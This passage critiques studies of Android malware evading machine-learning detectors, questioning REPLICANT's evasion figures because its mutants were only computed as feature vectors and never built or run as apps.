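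Mutants can also enter the training data without any special effort by the developers. Herzog and colleagues simulated this by disguising all new malware with greedy transplantation from January 2022 on, so some of the mutants were among the 400 apps that got correct labels each month. Drebin's evasion rate stayed at 100%. The rate fell to 79.6% for the random forest, 55.4% for the network of Grosse and colleagues and 26.0% for DRMD. But DRMD's improvement may apply mainly to greedy mutants, because REPLICANT easily evaded the copy of DRMD trained on them.

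### Computed features and broken apps

McFadden and colleagues report 379,680 "attack evaluations" and call theirs the largest study of malware evasion. Each evaluation is one run of a method against a detector in a particular setting, so the total is not a number of apps. Running ten methods on 1,764 pairings, ten times each on two versions of the dataset, produced 352,800 of the evaluations.

The researchers computed the mutants' features but don't report building or running the apps. They calculated which features would be added by each piece of code that earlier teams had taken from benign apps, then combined those features with the malware's own. They excluded pieces with conflicting class names and limited the permissions and classes that a piece could add. These rules make the feature vectors more realistic than freely edited ones. The evaluations are still feature-space tests, because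 no finished app went through the detector, although the paper describes REPLICANT as a problem-space attack.

This matters because transplantation often breaks apps. If REPLICANT's mutants worked as often as the repaired transplants in *DroidBreaker* (64% or 76%), its corrected evasion rate would be between 50% and 60% instead of 78.8%. This estimate is rough because REPLICANT chooses different pieces and can add up to 100 of them, which might break more apps.

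The computed features could also be wrong, as the 2020 transplantation software's predictions were. McFadden and colleagues calculated the effects of their pieces themselves and may have caught more side effects than that software did. If they missed some, a mutant whose computed features evade a detector might be detected once someone builds it, or the reverse.

Training on broken mutants is less of a problem for a detector than missing working ones. A detector that learns to flag apps that would never run may lose some accuracy on ordinary apps, though it doesn't become easier to evade. But if the computed vectors leave out side effects that every working mutant has, the detector trains on the wrong examples. To find out how much of the drop from nearly 100% to 9.9% holds for working malware, researchers could build a sample of mutants against the hardened detectors, run them on a phone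 and extract their features again.
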